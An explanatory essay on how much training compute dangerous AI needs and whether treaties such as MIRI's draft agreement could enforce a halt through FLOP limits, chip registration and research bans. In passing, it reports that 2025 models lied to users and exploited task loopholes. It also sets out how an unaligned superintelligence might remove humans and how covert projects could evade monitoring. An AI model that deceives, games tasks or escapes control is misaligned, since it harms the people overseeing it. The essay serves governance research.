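# How much compute dangerous AI needs, and whether a global agreement could prevent it

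## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at almost all cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive work. A system is unaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Some researchers think a single unaligned system of this kind, whoever built it, could permanently end human control over the world, or human life. They want governments to agree that nobody will build AI this capable until somebody knows how to do it safely.

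Whether a global agreement could prevent dangerous AI depends partly on how many computer chips it takes to build. If it takes a hundred thousand specialised chips, only a few states and companies can attempt it, and their data centres are hard to hide. If a few dozen chips are enough, the agreement has to bind universities, small firms, criminal groups and every government, and inspectors have to look for equipment that fits in a room. Much of the dispute over coordination is about which of these is true, and for how long.

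### Why one system could matter to everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, has published a compact version of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the way developers make current AI. An automated process adjusts a large model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and no engineer writes the rules by which the model behaves. Nobody can tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or set them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers therefore find out what a model does by testing it, which leaves open what it would do in situations unlike the tests. The paper adds that developers had not solved easier problems either, since users could still trick the leading models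 of 2025 into producing forbidden outputs, and some of those models lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks.

Developers can patch these faults in a weak system. The next step in the argument is that patching stops working once a system is more capable than the people trying to correct it. Such a system might remove humans deliberately, for instance to keep them from building a powerful competitor, or it might destroy what humans need to survive as a side effect of pursuing some unrelated goal. AGI matters here mainly as a route to ASI. A human-level system that could do AI research might help produce a far more capable successor within months or a few years, which is why Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds such a system.

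If all this is right, it makes little difference where the system is built. A takeover by something more capable than any government would affect other countries too, so most developers being cautious would not protect anyone from the least cautious one. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China together, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest actor caught up, probably in a couple of years. They say the distance from today's frontier to ASI is unclear, so these are estimates of how soon others would catch up, not of when a catastrophe would happen.

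The weakest point is the premise that alignment will remain unsolved. Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend it, and they discuss the hope that early AGI systems could do the missing alignment research, which they regard as a gamble. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone develops AI that outperforms humans at every task. The survey measures opinion in a field with no track record on the question. Still, a government does not need certainty to want an agreement. It might give up a lot to avoid the risk if it put the chance at one in ten, but hardly anything if it put the chance near zero.

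### Compute, chips and time

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that "compute" covers both the chips that run AI and the amount of calculation they perform. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The article compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Just as a slow car can cover any distance given enough time, a small set of chips can perform any number of FLOP.

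Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

AI models use compute in training and in inference. Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers run a large and varied body of data through the model, which acquires its general abilities. In post-training, they refine it, for example by fine-tuning it on material for a specific task or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Many published estimates of "training compute" count only the final pre-training run. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. One request takes far less compute than training did, but a model with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use more compute for inference than it did for training.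 Copies of a model can also run on separate machines, so a regime that acts only after training has to control every place where a copy might run. This is the main reason proposals for a halt concentrate on training.

How long would a small cluster need for a large run? Sixteen chips is a useful case because it is the largest group that the MIRI proposal would leave outside monitored facilities, and 10^24 FLOP is the size above which the proposal would ban training. An H100 performs about 2×10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, in low-precision arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume 50% utilisation:

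16 × 2×10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6×10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ 1.6×10^16 = 6.25×10^7 seconds, or about 723 days

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days for the same case; the difference comes from rounding. With 1,000 chips, the rate rises to 10^18 FLOP per second and the run takes 10^6 seconds, or less than twelve days. The table extends the calculation to a run a hundred times as large and to a cluster of 100,000 chips. The table's prices are multiples of the 2025 price for sixteen chips and exclude buildings and electricity.

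| H100s | Approximate price of the chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 723 days | 198 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |

If dangerous AI takes 10^26 FLOP, a project that wants it within weeks must spend billions of dollars on chips. If it takes 10^24 FLOP, a project could build it just as quickly with tens of millions of dollars, or in two years with half a million. MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks somebody might notice it, but concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of sixteen chips. A project could also rent chips instead of buying them, and MIRI estimates that this would cost around a million dollars for a 10^24 FLOP run.

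### The requirement and the threshold

The compute requirement is the least training compute, measured in FLOP, with which anyone could build dangerous AI at a given date. It depends on the state of technology, and nobody knows its value. Scaling laws are formulas that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but that error does not translate directly into an ability to do AI research or escape control. The formulas also hold only for fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving.

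A compute threshold is a legal limit, measured in FLOP or chips, above which an authority monitors or bans training. Negotiators choose where to set it. If they set it above the compute required for dangerous AI, someone can build dangerous AI legally, and if they set it far below, they forbid a lot of useful and harmless work. MIRI describes its choice of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this much compute is not enough for ASI with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, so the figure should not be taken as an estimate of where the danger starts. Better algorithms can also lower the requirement each year, while the threshold in a treaty stays the same until the parties change it.

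Thresholds are set in FLOP rather than by what a model can do because developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, and for the most dangerous systems that may be too late. Developers can calculate the compute before they start, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. But compute is an imprecise measure of a model's abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that many post-training methods improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The article concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny of a model, and that there should be a procedure for updating the threshold.

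Existing laws use thresholds in roughly that way. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. An amendment of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*,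 2026). The threshold is becoming outdated. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026 (Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). All developers above the threshold must report critical incidents, and those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). So does the FRONTIER Act, which was still a bill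 before Congress in late November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws based on transparency and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Neither the EU's Act nor SB 53 caps training compute, so a developer who meets their requirements may train a model of any size.

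### Five conditions for coordination

A prohibition needs much more than a unit of measurement. For an agreement to prevent unaligned AGI, five things have to be true together.

1. The compute requirement is high now. "High" here means higher than what a project could assemble without anyone noticing, so the condition depends on the inspectors as well as on the technology.

2. The requirement stays high long enough. Scher and colleagues think that making ASI safe could take decades. Against this works catch-up algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that others have already reached. Suppose it cuts the need to a third each year, a rate that Scher and colleagues take from earlier research. A group with sixteen chips that waited a year before starting its 723-day run would then need only 241 days, and would finish almost four months earlier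 than if it had begun at once. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with enough chips can run and modify them, may shorten the path further, because whoever starts from one has no pre-training to pay for.

3. Inspectors can find the chips and the projects. Hidden capacity is the stock of AI chips that exist outside any monitoring regime and whose location the regime does not know. Every method of enforcement also has a breaking point: a compute threshold, or a size of facility, below which it stops working. The usual comparison is with nuclear safeguards, the inspections and material accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

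4. The main parties want to stop. At a minimum these are the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, together with the companies that do the work. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

5. Violations meet a response. Inspections can reveal cheating, but they cannot restrain a state that openly walks out. What counts then is breakout time, the time that state needs to go from openly breaking the agreement to having the banned system. It could be short if monitored chips are still standing in data centres. If states had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far longer to intervene.

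The main positions in the debate differ over which of these conditions fails. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now. They think political will is missing, but expect it to grow as leaders come to understand the danger. Others expect the compute needed for dangerous AI to fall until no inspectorate could cover everyone who has enough, in which case even willing governments would fail. A third group doubts that rival states would agree to a halt or enforce one, or thinks states should reduce the danger by other means. These disagreements are connected because the faster the compute requirement falls, the less time governments have to change their minds. If they agree to act late, the chips and methods may already have spread too widely for inspectors to track.

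## The case that a halt can be enforced while training needs thousands of chips

Some researchers think governments could enforce a halt with tools they already have, provided they act while frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips. Chips are easier to control than software, which anyone can copy, because very few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain in 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, probably in only two or three plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that those plants used to print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominated the special memory that AI chips need. China has begun to build its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues think the existing one would be hard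 to copy in secret.

If this argument is right, a coalition of the United States, China and the chip-making countries could decide who gets to train a frontier model. The draft agreement that Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta published in November 2025 sets out such an arrangement in fifteen articles. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Proving that a developer intended to build ASI would be very difficult, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above the agreed limits as an attempt to build it.

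### Limits on training

Member states would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. This is slightly less than developers had used for some near-frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. Scher and colleagues expected models below the limit to be safe with the methods of mid-2025, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. Arms control treaties have set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

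The ban would not apply to models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them, so nobody could recall those models. People could keep using existing models but could not post-train them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Without this limit, a developer could start from a published model and improve it indefinitely.

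Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would submit its code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give officials supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do that much computation, so a hobbyist is unlikely to pass the limit by accident. The technical body could also exempt specialised work, such as medical or self-driving systems, even above 10^24 FLOP.

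A limit in FLOP can be measured before training starts, and it leaves governments less to argue about than a description of forbidden abilities would. The United States and the Soviet Union also chose a numerical limit in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. MIRI points out that compute is a better guide to a model's abilities when algorithms are not improving. The FLOP limits therefore depend on the agreement's restrictions on research.

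### Old chips and new ones

To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Each state would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a facility open to inspection. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university lab. The limit would apply to linked chips as a group, so an owner could not avoid it by dividing them among several machines. Owners would keep their property, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres could stay where they are. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

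The registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is a compromise. A higher threshold would let unregistered clusters reach the training limit sooner, and a lower one would require inspectors to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight. They are also inconsistent about how long registration would take. The agreement gives states 120 days to find and gather all the clusters it covers, but in an appendix on implementation they expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents to run into the second year.

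A halt would have to cover existing chips, even though tracking only new ones would be much easier and the new ones may soon outnumber the old. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. If 100,000 hidden chips are enough to train a dangerous system, they will still be enough after factories have made ten million more. Governments could not rely on owners to report their chips, because some would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back. Owners could also decline to install tracking software.

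New chips pose fewer problems. Inspectors would follow them from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement's governing council could also cap yearly production, so that no state could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow connections between them could prevent training while still allowing inference. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. These checks would complicate the agreement, but they would let existing AI services continue. Countries would also have an incentive to join, because the coalition would allow only members to own such chips.

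### Why research has to stop too

If better algorithms keep cutting the compute requirement by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about twelve in four years, too few to require registration. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be enough to train dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues add that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own, roughly two years of progress at the average rate. Governments could anticipate a steady decline and adjust the limits, but a jump might give them no warning. Other approaches to AI might need little compute from the start.

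States would therefore prohibit or supervise research into better training methods for general-purpose models, into training spread across many sites, and into faster or more efficient chips. They would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. The United States has restricted research in a similar way since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. Biologists also restricted their own research at the Asilomar conference in 1975, where they agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

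Chip controls alone would not stop this research. MIRI, in *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement* (2025), cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations were developed and tested with less computing power than sixteen H100s provide, so chip controls would have blocked only the remaining third. MIRI is more hopeful about monitoring people, because few have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, with perhaps hundreds who are critical to frontier work. MIRI's post includes a guess that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped. Governments could interview such people and place auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research. The list of approved techniques would also help, since nobody could use more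 than 10^22 FLOP to test a new method in a monitored data centre without revealing it to the inspectors.

This part of the proposal is the least finished. MIRI admits that it has no good working definition of restricted research and has not settled on a way to verify the ban. The distinction between improving a product and improving the model inside it would cause constant disputes. AI systems that can do research are a bigger problem, because watching 500 people achieves much less if software can replace them. In November 2025, MIRI's author believed that AI was not yet driving progress in the field, but said that it might soon do so and that this was one of the main reasons to act quickly.

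### Outsiders, cheats and the council

Even a joint American and Chinese pause would last only until somebody else caught up, perhaps in a couple of years, so the agreement also has to constrain countries that never sign it. Members would refuse by default to sell those countries AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but each sale of manufacturing equipment would need the council's consent. The rules differ because chips last only a few years, while a factory could supply a country long after it left the agreement.

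In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), MIRI expects the number of useful chips outside the coalition to shrink as they fail or become obsolete. It says outsiders could also do damage by recruiting researchers from member countries, hosting secret work for members that want to cheat, or undercutting companies that have to pay for compliance. To draw outsiders in, the coalition would offer access to its supervised computing facilities, and its richer members would help pay for monitoring. Members would also block imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and ban their own citizens from funding, teaching or joining a prohibited project anywhere in the world.

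One reader of MIRI's post on covert projects asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building ASI, since a cartel has plenty of money and could recruit researchers who had lost their jobs. The author replied that governments already face this problem with weapons of mass destruction, and would deal with it by suppressing smuggling and discouraging experts from defecting. That answer is reasonable if the cartel needs thousands of chips and a large team of specialists, but poor if sixteen chips are enough.

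If a state or group pressed ahead anyway, members could escalate from sanctions and visa bans to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence could act alone. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, by the Stuxnet cyberweapon around 2010 and by Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. They spell out these measures in the agreement because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what to expect. They accept that governments could abuse some of the agreement's powers, but think an uncontrolled race to ASI would be more likely to end in authoritarian rule.

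A council would govern all this, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries' participation matters most, and that a small council can act quickly. It would decide by consensus, which makes the agreement hard to weaken under political pressure but also lets either country veto a short-notice inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services or contemplate an attack on a nuclear-armed state. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), avoids the veto. Its council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and can order an inspection by majority vote. The great powers would be less likely to accept this, since other countries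 could outvote them on access to their own facilities.

### Where to set the limit

Other plans would also control AI through its hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips, clusters and supply chains that would prevent training above "agreed safety thresholds". Proposed thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, the same figure Scher and colleagues chose two years later. Anthony Aguirre's *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human (2025) sets it at 10^27 FLOP.

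The table converts these limits into rental costs and numbers of chips. The costs are scaled in proportion from MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, and the numbers of chips assume H100s at 50% utilisation. Both are rough, partly because the proposals count operations differently. Aguirre, for instance, also counts the operations used to train any larger model that supplied data for the new one.

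| Proposal | Training ban above | Oversight from | Cost of renting chips for the largest legal run | H100s needed to finish it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | $1 million | 116 |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | $1 million | 116 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | $1 million | 116 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $1 billion | 116,000 |

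A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would restrict start-ups and well-funded universities as well as the largest companies. A ban above 10^27 FLOP would affect only organisations that can spend about a billion dollars on one run. A run at 10^25 FLOP, the figure at which EU law presumes systemic risk, would cost about $10 million and use about 1,160 chips. MIRI cites a 2025 estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more compute than that.

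The higher limit is far easier to enforce. A data centre with 116,000 H100s uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide, whereas Scher and colleagues think clusters start to get quite hard to find below about 100 chips. MIRI says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring when it chose its limit. Aguirre would require close verification only for clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more, compared with 16 in the MIRI draft.

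But Aguirre's limit would permit much more powerful models, so he relies on other rules to control them. A developer whose system combined strong autonomy, generality and intelligence would need official approval before training it, and would have to show that its risk was within guaranteed bounds before releasing it. He would also cap the speed of any running AI system at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s. Regulators would therefore have to judge the safety of very capable systems below the limit, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can yet do.

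Both Aguirre and Miotti expect governments to lower their limits as algorithms improve. They would need to, because a fixed limit becomes weaker over time. The 10^24 figure stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could do what would have taken nine times as much compute in 2023. At that rate, better algorithms would make up the whole difference between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP in a little over six years.

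### Setting a limit without knowing the requirement

MIRI compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and who should therefore brake hard. This is a good argument for a low limit, but not for any particular number. The better argument for 10^24 FLOP is that developers had trained dozens of larger models by mid-2025, and MIRI did not consider even the frontier models of the time capable of the catastrophe it fears. Negotiators can therefore set the limit without knowing how much compute dangerous AI needs, as long as they have good reason to believe that it needs more than 10^24 FLOP with the methods available when the agreement begins, and that research restrictions will keep the requirement above that level.

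Even then, somebody might secretly train above the limit. MIRI's author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Most would presumably be scattered among many owners, but suppose a state gathered 10,000 of them at one site. Those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in twelve days, 10^26 in about four months and 10^27 in just over three years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of that size, but are unsure about one with 1,000 chips. The smaller site would need four months to perform 10^25 FLOP and over three years to perform 10^26. The agreement would therefore have a lot of room for error if dangerous AI takes 10^27 FLOP, and very little if it takes 10^25. If it takes less than 10^24, a developer could build it legally, even at a monitored site.

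The limit on post-training is even weaker. Someone with sixteen H100s would not have to register them, and in about ten weeks could put 10^23 FLOP of further training into a published model. How much this matters depends on how much that training could improve the model, which is also unknown.

Scher and colleagues concede that letting chips remain in use shortens breakout time. A state that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform even 10^27 FLOP in less than four months. The draft requires a departing member to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters, but a government determined to build ASI could ignore both requirements. Sanctions would probably be too slow to stop it, and they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The remaining options are sabotage and force. Scher and colleagues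 mention stronger precautions, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or hardware that stops working unless several countries keep renewing its licence. They left these out of the draft to keep deterrence measures to a minimum, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

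Scher and colleagues also concede that the design suits AI as it was in 2025, when better models generally needed larger training runs. They already saw signs of change in OpenAI's o-series models, which improve their answers by using more compute at inference. In the conference version of their paper, published in July 2026, they still describe the agreement as technically sufficient "if implemented today" and say that the political will for it does not exist. In the meantime, they suggest that the United States and China could begin with a joint declaration and secure lines of communication, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits.

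Each of these steps takes time, and the agreement becomes less effective as time passes. When MIRI explained its thresholds in November 2025, it imagined that the agreement would take effect in one to two years. If the compute requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP by then would achieve as much as a run of between 3×10^24 and 9×10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods. That is as much as developers used to train DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, so the safety margin below those models would be gone before the ban began. Delay also gives governments more time to build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues thought probably did not exist on a large scale in 2025.

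## The case that falling requirements will defeat any agreement

Delay weakens the MIRI agreement, but some people doubt that any such agreement could last, no matter how early governments signed it. Many parties already have AI chips, researchers publish their methods, and both chips and methods keep improving. In their view, the number of parties able to build dangerous AI will therefore grow until one of them builds it.

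Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that the world can't just decide not to build it, because GPUs (the chips used for AI) are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms is constantly improving. He thought five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer could, followed by weaker developers with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

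Yudkowsky gives no derivation for the two years or the five developers. He uses them to illustrate that alignment research has a deadline. Researchers have to succeed before the least careful capable developer builds a dangerous system, and on their first attempt with such a system, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

### Easy nuclear weapons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery were enough to make a nuclear bomb.

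Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries after the first cities were destroyed, using constant surveillance and brutal punishments, but people would have hidden some.

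Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law on their territory or solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

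The more damage one weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, he expects somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years. Unaligned AGI would resemble the pathogen if one system is enough to end human control.

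AGI is worse in one respect, because its builder could cause a catastrophe without wanting one. A developer might wrongly believe that a system was safe, or know the risk and go ahead for fear of a rival. Bostrom illustrates the second case by imagining that physicists in 1945 had found a 1% chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project might still have tested the bomb, in case Germany built one first.

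The thought experiment is much less informative about whether AGI will ever be that easy to build. For now, large numbers of AI chips are hard to obtain, more like enriched uranium than glass.

### A superintelligence trained on a gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a brain, expects the requirements to fall abruptly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he writes that he believes large language models will never reach ASI, and that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm that can. The human brain is his evidence that such an algorithm exists. He argues that it must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, yet the same design has learned farming, physics and rocketry.

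Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system of this kind would take about one consumer gaming GPU. Once the new approach could do anything impressive, reaching ASI might take between zero and thirty person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train ASI from scratch. Knowing the location of every giant data centre would help governments only slightly, because the dangerous work would consist of researchers experimenting with toy models and sharing code. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate such work that the idea is not worth discussing.

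In the post, he neither defends the hardware estimate nor argues for his belief that language models will fall short. In the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, one reader objected that only intuition supported the claim that a small group would suddenly reach the frontier. Another pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. A third thought the idea had recently become more plausible because computing was now so cheap. That reader roughly estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3×10^23 FLOP, cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later.

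Sixteen unregistered H100s could complete a run of that size in about seven months. So if Byrnes's algorithm exists, the MIRI draft's chip limits would not stop anyone who knew it. Cheap computing makes the algorithm easier to look for, but nobody can say how long the search will take. Byrnes guesses that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

Yudkowsky describes the ability to build dangerous AI spreading steadily to weaker developers, which inspectors could keep up with for a while by lowering their compute limits. Byrnes expects a jump that would make those limits useless almost at once.

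### How the risk grows with the number of parties

Suppose each capable party has a 2% chance of building an unaligned AGI in a given year, and one such system is enough for a catastrophe. Each party then has a 98% chance of not building one. If the parties' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* parties builds it is 1 − 0.98^*n*:

5 parties: 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

200 parties: 1 − 0.98^200 = 98.2%

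The 2% is only an illustration. At that rate, the yearly risk passes 50% with 35 parties. The risk also builds up over time, so five parties over forty years are as dangerous as 200 parties in one year. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. To keep the total risk at 1% a year, an agreement would have to reduce each party's yearly chance to about 0.2% with five parties, or about 0.005% with 200.

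The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Yearly risk with 5 parties | Yearly risk with 200 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent, one system is enough | 10% | 98% |
| Nine years in ten, nobody can succeed; in the tenth, each party has a 20% chance | 7% | 10% |
| Five parties have 2% each and any others have 0.01% each | 10% | 11% |
| Other actors stop 80% of the dangerous systems | 2% | 55% |
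| Other actors stop 99% of the dangerous systems | 0.1% | 4% |

The total chance depends heavily on whether the parties' chances are independent. Developers read the same papers and use similar chips, so they may all lack the same idea. In the second row, each party still has an average chance of 2% a year, but adding parties cannot raise the total above 10%. This limit is less reassuring over a longer period, because new methods keep giving everyone another chance.

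The assumption that all parties have equal chances matters less than it seems to. If half of the 200 parties had a 4% chance and the other half had none, the risk would still be 98%. It matters more whether newcomers are as likely to succeed as earlier parties. They may not be, since a small group with just enough chips might lack the skill or the interest. But with Byrnes's tens of thousands of actors, even tiny chances add up to a large risk. Ten thousand parties with a 0.01% chance each would produce a yearly risk of 63%.

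The assumption that one system is enough depends on the premise that nobody could stop it. If others could stop such systems very reliably, the number of capable parties would matter much less. With 200 parties, stopping four systems out of five would still leave a risk of more than half.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares still want a treaty

Yudkowsky has written that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, but in 2022 he made an exception for a complete halt to progress in hardware and software. The international ban that he and Nate Soares call for in their 2025 book is an attempt at such a halt.

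The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a monitoring regime cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. Even if nobody trained another language model, people could study the existing ones and find more efficient algorithms. The treaty would therefore be temporary, but it would give researchers time in which they might learn to make ASI safe.

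How long the treaty could delay dangerous AI depends on how well it restrains research. Suppose dangerous AI needs 10^27 FLOP today. If the requirement kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, it would reach the draft's training limit in about six years. If stopping the top researchers slowed progress as much as MIRI guesses, it would reach the limit in about nineteen years. Both the starting point and MIRI's guess could easily be wrong, but without the research limits, the chip limits would cause a much shorter delay.

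In their online answer *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, controls would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore restricts research into training methods for such hardware. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. If somebody made a dangerous discovery, the head of the treaty's agency could tighten the training limits, the chip limits and the research rules at once, for up to thirty days without the council's approval. This would help if the agency heard about the discovery, but a researcher who worked alone and published nothing could escape its notice.

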